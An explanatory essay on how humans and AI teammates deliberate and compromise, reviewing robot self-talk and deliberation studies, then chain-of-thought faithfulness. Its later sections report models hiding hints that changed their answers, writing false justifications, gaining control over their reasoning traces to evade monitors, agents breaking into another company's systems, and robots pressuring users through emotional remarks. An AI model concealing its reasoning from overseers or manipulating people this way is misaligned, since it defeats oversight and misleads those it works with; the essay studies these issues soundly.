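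In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. A flawed answer would respect the user's choice to install it themselves but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
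| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied, but their general trust in it was no higher. They also accepted flawed answers more often when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). Being asked how they wanted to install the lock also seems to have reassured them about the delivery date.

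The questions made the answers fit people's preferences better, which gave people a good reason to accept more of them. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain the higher acceptance. For just the paragraph containing the mistake, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. In this experiment, two-thirds of the answers were flawed, and the questions lowered the share of good decisions (sound answers accepted and flawed ones rejected) from 61% to 57%. If the assistant were right 70% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, 68% of decisions would be good with questions and 61% without. These figures are rough because personal taste gave some people a reason to reject a sound answer.

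The smart-lock exchange also shows how limited common ground can be. The user and the assistant had established that the user would install the lock, but not that the assistant had taken the deadline into account. If the assistant had repeated the requirement alongside the delivery date, the user could have checked one against the other. Its friendly question about preferences mostly just made the user feel heard.

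### Making the plan together

*Dialogue is the Plan*, a short paper by İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, traces such failures partly to how engineers build AI agents. Many agents plan privately and use language only to receive instructions and report results. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM, and the other replies "Confirmed." Both wrongly assume they are in the same time zone. The reply looks like acceptance, but it doesn't reveal what the second agent understood. If the reply had named the time zone, the first agent could have caught the mistake.

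İnan and colleagues want conversation to be part of planning. A user who watches an agent's reasoning trace can see a plan take shape, but can't contribute to it unless the agent pauses for input. The paper recommends that agents treat asking a question as an action and weigh it against their other options. It also recommends a shared record, separate from the agent's private memory, that holds only what both partners have accepted. For the drone, "the operator probably means the footbridge" would stay in private memory until she confirmed it.

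A simple calculation shows how an agent might decide when to ask. Let *q* be the chance that its interpretation is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer will settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the drone is 90% sure which bridge the operator means, a wrong guess would waste ten minutes, and a question takes 15 seconds. Guessing would waste one minute on average, so the drone should ask. If it were 99% sure, guessing would waste six seconds on average, so it should guess. An agent that overestimates *q* will ask too little, however good its rule is. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that *c* should also include the risk that people will check the result less carefully after a question.

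The paper by İnan and colleagues is conceptual, reports no new experiments, and assumes that everyone is cooperating in good faith. Its criticism does not apply to every agent, since two of the systems it surveys, ReSpAct and SpeakRL, treat speaking as an action and clarify instructions before carrying them out.

*Turning AI into a problem-solving teammate* describes an attempt by the research institute SRI to build a partner of this kind. In the project, called COLLEAGUE, people and AI agents are meant to decide on goals and plans together. A component called the Collaboration Manager determines when the system should give an update, ask for clarification, make a plan or monitor its progress. The system also takes account of a speaker's pitch, volume and pauses, which can show that a request is urgent even when the words don't. SRI is developing the system as a robot that works with a laboratory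 technician to design and carry out experiments.

SRI reports proofs of concept but no measurements of how well people and COLLEAGUE work together. The team plans to compare its planner with simpler ones, replace the components one at a time with basic versions, and then watch people solve real problems with the system. Replacing the Collaboration Manager would be the most useful test of conversation's value, because it could show whether choosing when to speak makes a machine a better partner when its other abilities stay the same.

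## Does hearing the deliberation help a human and an AI reach a compromise?

Hearing an AI's reasons can help when some plan would suit both sides but neither has thought of it. Suppose the operator of the search drone wants it to cover the whole ridge before dark. The goals its designers gave it include keeping enough battery to fly home, so it proposes to search only around the footbridge. If they can't agree, the drone returns to base and the ground team carries on alone. The payoffs below are invented, and the drone's payoff measures how well each outcome meets those goals.

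| Outcome | Operator | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's plan: search the whole ridge | 10 | 2 |
| Drone's plan: search only around the footbridge | 3 | 9 |
| No agreement | 4 | 4 |
| Third plan: search the near half of the ridge, then land beside the ground team | 7 | 7 |

The drone would do better going home than following the operator's plan, and the operator would rather have no agreement than the drone's plan. Only the third plan gives both more than 4, so it is the only acceptable compromise.

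If the drone refuses to search the ridge without explaining why, the operator may assume that the wind is the problem and offer to wait, which wouldn't help. If it says that it is saving 40% of its battery for the flight home, she can point out that the ground team could bring it back by truck. They need both the drone's information about its battery and the operator's information about the truck to find this third plan, in which the drone searches the ridge and rides back.

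Giving reasons can also weaken the drone's bargaining position. Once the operator knows that the drone will accept anything better than 4, she can hold out for a plan worth 9 to her and 5 to the drone. Both would still gain, but she would gain much more. The drone's smaller gain matters if its goals protect someone else, such as the people it flies over.

The example also assumes that neither side can impose its plan. If the drone has to obey a repeated order, the operator gets 10 by insisting, and she can't get more from any compromise. Hearing the drone's reasons might still change what she wants, but she doesn't need to bargain. Pepper's partner at the lunch table was in this position.

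### Pepper's 60 trials

The table-setting experiment by Pipitone and Chella is the best-known test of whether self-talk helps a robot and a person settle conflicts. A single participant made 30 requests to the robot, Pepper, with its self-talk on and 30 with it off. In each set, 20 requests led to a conflict because the request broke etiquette, the object was already on the table, or part of the robot wasn't working.

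| | With self-talk | Without self-talk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant rated transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time spent resolving a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time from request to action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

Pipitone and Chella conclude that self-talk helps the robot resolve conflicts. However, the trials with self-talk took about 27 minutes longer in total, or nearly three and a half minutes for each of the eight extra successes. Pipitone and Chella argue that the extra time is not downtime, because the partner spends it listening or answering.

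When asked to place the napkin on the fork, Pepper took 56 seconds to resolve the conflict and 67 seconds to start moving, because it talked through the etiquette before asking its partner's permission. By the time it asked, the partner knew what Pepper objected to and where it would rather put the napkin.

Pepper never asked why the partner wanted the napkin on the fork, and neither of them suggested another place for it. Pepper could only have used a yes or a no anyway. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2023 paper on robots that recommend actions, describes simulations comparing a robot that follows literal orders with one that acts on its estimate of what the person wants. Once the partner confirms, Pepper follows the literal order, like the first robot. Only the second kind of robot might work out that the partner wants the napkin within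 reach and offer to put it beside the fork.

The scoring also favoured the talking robot. Pipitone and Chella counted a trial as successful if Pepper started the requested action without breaking the rules. They also counted it as a success when Pepper broke the etiquette after asking permission. Without self-talk, Pepper either did nothing or broke the etiquette without asking, and they counted both as failures. The silent robot couldn't succeed at this request because it couldn't ask permission.

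Something similar happened when the partner asked for a fork that was already on the table. The silent robot stopped and said aloud why it could not do it. Pipitone and Chella scored the trial as a failure, and the partner rated it as not transparent, even though he had heard the reason. The talking robot said that the fork was already there and asked what he really wanted. He asked for the glass instead, and the trial counted as a success. This cleared up a misunderstanding, which is useful, but it was not a compromise, since the partner simply made a new request.

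Only ten of the silent robot's trials had no conflict, so it must still have succeeded in at least eight of its 20 conflict trials. A robot could also skip the self-talk and ask, "The etiquette puts the napkin on the plate. Do you still want it on the fork?" That would give the partner the same choice in a few seconds. The magazine Communications of the ACM reported that Pepper learned to perform tasks better by rehearsing them in its self-talk, although its knowledge was fixed.

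### Carrying a table with a robot

In a larger experiment, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared different things a robot can say during a disagreement. The 151 participants carried a virtual table out of a room with HERB, a mobile robot with arms. They watched videos of the robot and clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table. If a participant and HERB turned in opposite directions, the table stayed where it was. HERB could end up facing the door or the room. Facing the door was better because its sensors could then detect the exit, but participants didn't know this. The researchers started the table at a slight angle to make the worse option look closer.

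HERB's program estimates each partner's adaptability, *α*, which is the chance that they switch direction after a disagreement. It separately estimates how likely they are to follow a spoken command. It starts with estimates based on earlier participants and updates them after every move. Then it chooses whether to keep pushing, say something or give way. The researchers let it give way because people in their pilot studies lost trust in a robot that never adapted.

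The program values facing the door at 20 and facing the room at 15, and each step of delay reduces the value of either by 10%. A simplified version of its decision shows how this works. If HERB gives way now, it gets 15. If it pushes for one more step and gives way only if that fails, it can expect

0.9 × [20*α* + 15(1 − *α*)]

This is more than 15 when *α* is above one third. So HERB should push a stubborn partner less than a flexible one, even though it is equally sure of its plan in both cases. The partner's wishes aren't part of the rewards, so they matter only because they affect how likely the partner is to give way.

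The researchers compared a silent robot with one that could give a command and one that could express confidence in its plan. They later tested a more assertive version of the confidence message on another 52 people.

| What HERB could say | People who adapted to its plan | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | Baseline |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent to baseline |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent to baseline |
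| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% | Comparable to "I think I know" |

The command worked significantly better than silence (*p* < 0.001) and better than "I think I know" (*p* = 0.003). The researchers found no significant difference between "I think I know" and silence, or between the two confident messages. The 100% also includes people who switched after the first disagreement and so never heard the command.

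Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the robot was trustworthy. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the command preserved trust and that "I think I know" did not. The second conclusion goes too far, because failing to show that two groups trusted the robot equally doesn't show that one trusted it less. Participants' comments do suggest some resentment. One said that HERB "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether its programmers had told it to oppose people.

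The confident message "I know the best way" gives no reason, so the partner has to trust the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues nevertheless describe the confident messages as telling people why, and the command as telling them how to do the task. A real reason would have been that HERB couldn't see the door from the other side, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing something like this. They contrast their result with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which the message "There is an obstacle ahead" improved driving. A driver can see the obstacle, but HERB's partner couldn't check whether HERB knew best.

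People who heard the command sometimes came up with a reason for it themselves. One correctly guessed that HERB was trying to see the doorway. People may find an order easier to accept when they can imagine a sensible motive for it, but this could also lead them to accept an order from a robot with a bad plan.

### Did they agree or give in?

Everyone in the command group ended up doing what the robot wanted, but the researchers did not ask them whether they had come to think its plan was better. Participants' comments were mixed. The person who guessed about the doorway seems to have seen some sense in the plan, while another said that HERB "wanted to be in control".

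No compromise was possible in this task, because the table could turn only one way or the other. In the conflict over the ridge, the drone and its operator each preferred no agreement to the other's plan, but a person who wants the table out of the room will probably prefer either direction to standing still. One side had to give way, and it was sensible to do so quickly, so a command helps by settling which side it will be.

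HERB always pushed for the better plan, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted a command to do something worse. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention an experiment in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, even though some had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. If people follow commands this readily, a high rate of adaptation is weak evidence that they understand or agree with the robot.

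### Learning what the other side wants

A person can learn about a machine's goals from its self-talk, but the machine also has to learn about the person's. In the drone example, the drone could have proposed the third plan itself if it had known that the operator cared mostly about the near half of the ridge, where the trail runs. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a game in which a person and a team of robots learn about each other's priorities.

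A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map to find a safe route. The scouts can also save time, investigate suspected bombs, explore more of the map and collect gold. Only the commander knows what percentage of the total importance each of these four goals has. In each round, every scout proposes a move and the team explains its reasons. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal, and the scouts revise their estimate of the percentages. They can make only one set of proposals per round, so the commander can't steer them by rejecting moves until the right one comes up.

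A simplified calculation shows how much the scouts can learn from a yes or a no. Suppose they think the commander is equally likely to care most about time or about gold. A commander who cared most about time would reject a detour for gold in 80% of cases, and one who cared most about gold would reject it in 20%. After one rejection, the chance that the commander cares most about time is 80%, and after a second it is about 94%.

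The real system also takes into account why the commander gave one set of answers rather than another. A commander who knows the scouts are learning will tend to choose the answers that teach them most, so an answer can reveal more than whether one move was acceptable.

The scouts' explanations show the commander what they currently believe about the priorities. If they justify a detour by saying gold matters, the commander can see the mistake and reject the move. This is close to what overt self-talk is supposed to do, although the system builds its explanations from templates and leaves out points it has already made.

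*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, a Beijing research institute involved in the work, reports that the robots' estimates matched the commander's priorities as early as a quarter of the way through the game. An average game had about 18 rounds of feedback, so a quarter would be four or five. People could read the robots' estimates accurately by about halfway. Yuan and colleagues compared three types of explanation and found that some helped people interact with the robots without improving their sense of how well the robots understood them.

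The scouts and the commander learned from each other, but only the scouts made concessions. They had no priorities of their own, and the game went well when they adopted the commander's. A drone with a battery limit does have a priority of its own, so it would have to learn the operator's priorities without giving that up. Knowing them would at least help it decide where to concede. If the operator puts 60% of the weight on the trail and 5% on the far slope, the drone can offer to search the trail and skip the slope.

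It may not always be worth the effort for an AI to adopt a person's priorities. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat (2024) found in simulations that a match between the robot's values and the person's is important for trust when the task is risky. In a study with people, a robot that adapted to their values during the task improved their trust and how well they thought it performed, but only when it had started with a poor idea of those values. Research on how people and machines influence each other's goals is sparse. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) identified only two studies in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment, and concludes that researchers do not yet understand well how these interactions affect alignment.

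### Talking a disagreement through

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built an AI that can revise its position during a discussion. The AI talks to the person rather than to itself, so the study doesn't test inner speech. But the AI comes closer to negotiation than Pepper did, because people could argue about particular reasons instead of accepting or rejecting a whole recommendation.

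The task was to predict whether a university would admit an applicant to graduate school. Participants rated how much each item in the applicant's profile, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the chance of admission. The AI then showed its own ratings, which came from a statistical model trained on synthetic applications. It pointed out where the ratings differed and invited the person to defend their view or question the AI's. The language model GPT-3.5 handled the conversation, using facts from the statistical model and its data.

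After each exchange, the AI could revise its rating with this formula:

new rating = [(1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × person's rating] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 points, while the person thinks they lower it by 5. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.6, the two ratings get equal weight and the AI moves to +4. If the argument is weak (*S* = 0.2), the AI moves only to +8.5. An AI with no uncertainty (*U* = 0) would move only halfway to the person's rating, even if the argument were perfect (*S* = 1).

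GPT-3.5 scored the arguments on nine qualities, including clarity, logic and evidence. A well-expressed argument for the wrong conclusion could therefore shift the AI's position more than a poorly expressed argument for the right one.

Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants to work with this AI, with an ordinary one that showed its recommendation and ratings but did not discuss them, or alone. Each participant judged four applicants. The researchers chose difficult cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time.

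| | Discussion | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI's right answers | 32% | 29% |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

People made better decisions after a discussion, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. They also trusted the AI less, which made sense given how often it was wrong. This benefit might not hold with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would decide correctly 65% of the time with discussion and 64% with explanation alone. Ma and colleagues warn that they don't know whether discussion would help when the AI performs well.

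People who had a discussion with the AI moved less towards its position than people who saw only an explanation. Ma and colleagues measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the AI's first estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The median was 0.085 for the discussion group and 0.54 for the explanation group. The discussion group made better decisions, and the AI's estimates moved towards theirs.

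Meeting halfway is a poor way to settle a question of fact, since one side may be right, and it can be a poor way to settle a question of fairness too. The AI had learned from its training data to add 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtract 4 for applicants from Asia. In the discussion group, 15 of the 48 participants noticed bias in the AI's opinions, and one said that penalising people for their country could be seen as racist. If such a person gave nationality no weight and argued well enough to move the AI halfway, the AI would still subtract two points for applicants from Asia. The drone's third plan gives each side more of what it needs instead of averaging their beliefs.

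The experiment doesn't show which part of the discussion helped. People in this group also rated every item before seeing the AI's view and spent seven times as long on each decision. Either might have made them more careful without any conversation. Ma and colleagues did not test an AI that discussed its ratings but refused to change them.

Participants disagreed about the AI's flexibility. Nineteen said its updates made them feel that it listened to and respected their opinions, but 11 thought it changed its mind too much and 13 didn't understand why or how it changed. One wondered whether it had responded to his argument or was programmed to follow his ratings. Both were true, because the formula moves the AI towards the participant's rating by an amount that depends on the strength of the argument. If the AI explained this, people could tell whether it had conceded because of their argument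 or would have done so anyway.

### When self-talk becomes pressure

In the controlled trust experiment by Pipitone and colleagues, the robot Pepper said to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him..." before breaking an etiquette rule for a participant. Communications of the ACM describes a similar exchange in which Pepper said it couldn't upset the person and would do as asked. Such remarks might influence people by making them feel responsible for the robot's feelings rather than by giving them a reason.

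In both cases Pepper was giving way, so the remark didn't pressure the person into accepting the robot's plan. But someone who has just heard Pepper say how much it wants to please them may feel awkward about asking it to break another rule. A designer could also use the same kind of remark to pressure the user. For example, a drone that said to itself, "I'd hate to let everyone down by running out of power," would make the operator uncomfortable about insisting on the ridge.

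Suppose guilt makes refusing the drone's plan feel worse, which lowers the operator's invented payoff for no agreement from 4 to 2. She will then accept the plan, which is still worth only 3 to her. An observer would see the two sides reach an agreement, but she would be worse off than if she had refused without feeling guilty.

The design of Pepper's speech makes this concern more serious. Pipitone and colleagues wrote Pepper's personal comments for participants to hear, but put them in its self-talk rather than its outer speech, so its most emotional remarks sound private. People know to be wary of flattery addressed to them, but they may be less suspicious of a remark they seem to have overheard.

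Some remarks that affect people's feelings are acceptable. A robot may draw attention to the needs of someone outside the discussion, and caring about that person may be the right response. The Palermo group tested something like this in an experiment on dementia care, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. A post about the research, *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, describes a virtual game in which participants helped a robot prepare lunch in a nursing home. Each participant set a place for a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot set places for diners without special needs. One group heard the robot's inner speech and a control group did not.

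The researchers wanted to know whether inner speech encourages phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. *Artificial consciousness*, an overview of research on ethical machines, explains that on this view people can't reduce wisdom to rules and have to acquire it through experience. After the game, participants filled in a questionnaire. According to the post, those who heard the inner speech were more aware of appropriate choices for the resident and showed more empathy, even if they had no caregiving experience.

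The post gives no scores or group sizes, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. It also doesn't separate the benefit of hearing a robot think from the benefit of hearing relevant facts. The experiment is weak evidence about compromise, because the participant and the robot prepared different places and had no conflict to settle. But it does suggest that a robot's inner speech may change what people pay attention to, which could help them find a plan that suits someone they had overlooked.

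Whether such influence is acceptable depends partly on whether the remark gives the listener information they can use. "The resident may not recognise a clear glass" would give a participant something to check and a reason to choose a coloured one. "I'd be so sad if she struggled" would pressure them to act without telling them what to do. Likewise, Pepper's partner can use the fact that the etiquette is flexible, and Pepper could state that fact without mentioning disappointment.

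None of these experiments measured whether emotional self-talk leads people to accept plans they would otherwise refuse. Trust ratings would be a poor way to find out, since people trusted HERB about as much when it could give commands as when it was silent.

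## Is the deliberation people hear the one that drives the AI?

In the search for the missing hiker, the drone said it was saving its battery for the flight home, and the operator offered to bring it back by truck. Suppose its planning software had avoided the ridge only because an old map marked it as closed airspace, and a language model without access to the map had supplied the battery as a plausible reason. The drone would accept the truck and agree to search the near half, but the planning software would still avoid the ridge.

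The operator would have been better off with a silent drone, because she would have known that she didn't understand the refusal and might have asked about the map. Instead, their agreement rests on an intent the drone never had, and the truck is waiting in the wrong place.

Nobody lied to her, and the explanation was fluent and relevant, but it lacked faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision.

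Unlike Pepper at the lunch table, a language model has no written rules that researchers can look up, so they test the faithfulness of its stated reasoning by experiment. Most of these experiments use models answering written questions, so the results are indirect evidence about robots and other AI teammates.

### How words and causes come apart

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasoning that leads to it. The model may need to write to work out the answer, but write text that doesn't match what it is working out. Or the exact choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

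No single test catches all of these. To check whether a model justified its answer after the fact, researchers plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it. To check whether the model uses the content of the trace, they cut or alter the text and see whether the answer changes. To check for information hidden in the wording, they rephrase the trace without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse.

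### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used a newer version of the test. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model which of Mars, Jupiter, Neptune and Venus has the shortest day. The model correctly answers Jupiter. The researcher then repeats the question and adds that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Neptune.

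If the model still answers Jupiter, the hint had no visible effect and the researcher sets the case aside. If it switches to Neptune, the researcher reads the trace. "I'm not certain, and the professor says Neptune" would count as faithful. "Neptune is compact for a giant planet, so it spins fastest" would not, because the hint seems to have changed the answer and the trace gives another reason. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the trace acknowledges the hint:

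faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed trace can still omit the hint that changed the answer.

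The researchers also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

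Young scored the traces in two ways. In the main method, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and three language models voted on the traces where it found none.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the main method | Acknowledged, by the word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
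| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the expert. The traces almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases the judge did not accept that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A trace might mention the professor, give a few facts about Neptune, and present the answer as the model's own conclusion.

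This matters for an AI teammate because its partner will often voice an opinion. Suppose the operator says she is fairly sure the hiker went to the road bridge. The drone changes its plan to agree with her but gives the wind direction as its reason. She will think the drone's reasoning independently supports her guess, when the drone only followed it.

### How far to trust the percentages

The faithfulness rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's version and 74.8% in Young's, and neither figure is the model's true rate of honesty. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests.

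Some switches may also be coincidences, because adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer when it was nearly undecided between two. If the hint's content had no influence, a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful, but the test counts that trace as unfaithful.

A deeper objection is that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it, as Zaman and Srivastava showed in a 2026 paper that Exame describes. The hint about Neptune might lead a model to recall facts about Neptune that then lead it to the answer. The trace would show those steps but not the hint that prompted them. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test.

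The operator needs the steps of the drone's route to find a mistake in it, but to judge whether the drone has confirmed her guess or merely repeated it, she needs to know where those steps came from.

Unfaithful traces also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments is wrong. If it also uses a different kind of argument each time, it may be defending its yes rather than comparing the rivers. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

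### Editing the trace

The other main test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Suppose a hall has 12 rows of 15 seats, and 30 seats are taken. A model writes that 12 × 15 = 180, and that 180 − 30 leaves 150 free. A researcher changes the 180 to 190 and has the model continue from there.

If the model answers 160, it used the 190 in the text. If it writes "wait, 12 × 15 is 180" and then answers 150, it corrected the mistake openly. But if it writes "190 − 30 = 150", it must have reached 150 some way other than the sum it wrote.

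In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of Claude models by cutting them short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing sentences. How much the answers depended on the traces varied widely between tasks, so a model's trace can reflect the reasoning behind its answer on one kind of problem but not on another.

Faithfulness can also vary within a single trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and measured how much the model's leaning towards its answer changed. Corrupting a step stopped making a difference about 70 to 85% of the way through the trace. The remaining text resembled Pepper's "I'm using the right arm", said after it had retrieved the movement. If AI teammates behave the same way, their closing remarks may be the least useful part of their deliberation, even though listeners are likely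 to remember them best.

### Why an imperfect trace is still worth reading

The strongest reason to expect useful traces is how most language models work. To produce each word, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in a single pass. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. So if a task is hard enough, the important steps should appear in the text, because the model can't do the task without writing them down.

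If this argument is right, the hint test understates how well a model's written reasoning reflects the reasoning that drives it on harder tasks. A model can accept a professor's hint without writing out any steps, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Planning a search of a whole valley takes many steps that depend on one another, and it would be harder for a model to plan one search while writing about another.

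Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable traces offer a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can search them for an intent to misbehave. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

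A trace can be unfaithful in some respects and still make a system easier to monitor. If a drone leaves out that the operator's tone influenced it but writes that it is about to cross a road, the operator can still stop it. OpenAI made a similar argument after a large group of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

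### Models need to write less

The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning applies only to tasks a model can't do without writing, and newer models can do more without it. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave models more than 30,000 questions without letting them write out any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long a person would need. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that would take a person a little over three minutes. The question length that models could handle at this accuracy had doubled roughly every year for six years.

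AISI later reported a much larger jump on maths problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models had managed problems of six minutes at most. The questions differ from Gould and Ward's, so the figures can't be compared directly, but both suggest that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

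This means a task that once had to leave a written record for a teammate to read may no longer leave one. For example, planning a route around a closed bridge might take a person five minutes. An earlier model would have to write out its plan, while a later one might just give the route, perhaps with a reason added for politeness.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what the trace contains. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

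Models' control over their reasoning traces has grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, whose title gives its main finding. Six months later, with traces of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions to change how it wrote its reasoning 60.9% of the time. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, as the Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

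A model that can change its trace on request will not necessarily do so unasked. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. But when models could barely control their traces, readers could assume that the text had not been arranged for an audience. They can't make that assumption about Astra, so they have to rely on the model having no reason to arrange its trace.

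Reports from other developers are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in more powerful models. No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and the companies measure it differently, so their claims are hard to compare.

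In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the decline to several stages of development. Better initial training and some design changes let models do more without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over the trace. The OpenAI researchers call these abilities imperfect signs of monitorability but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

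A developer can slow this down by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Инк reports earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short trace. The small model was easier to check but needed more computing power. A robot designer might face the same choice between a teammate that thinks briefly and one that takes longer but leaves more reasoning to read.

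### When the trace misleads the reader

More text does not always help a reviewer. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full trace.

Exame notes that OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the reviewer did worse. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. The trace may also have made the violations look reasonable, much as people in the fact-checking study accepted more answers when a confident sentence followed the reasoning. In other experiments, reviewers who could read the trace caught problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Either way, a listener should decide what a machine's actions show before considering its reasons.

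### Readable or faithful?

Rewarding a model for clear, reassuring text can make the text less faithful. Suppose a developer notices that a model sometimes writes "the user wants to hear yes, so I'll agree", and sets an automated grader to deduct points whenever this thought appears. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer agreeing just to please the user, or by doing so without writing it down. Both changes earn the same score, and the second may be easier to learn. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a reasoning trace can create pressure to hide an intention rather than give it up.

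To avoid this pressure, a developer can hide the trace from the automated grader and score only the answer or the action. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for making the trace look good. OpenAI made a similar argument for leaving o1's trace untrained.

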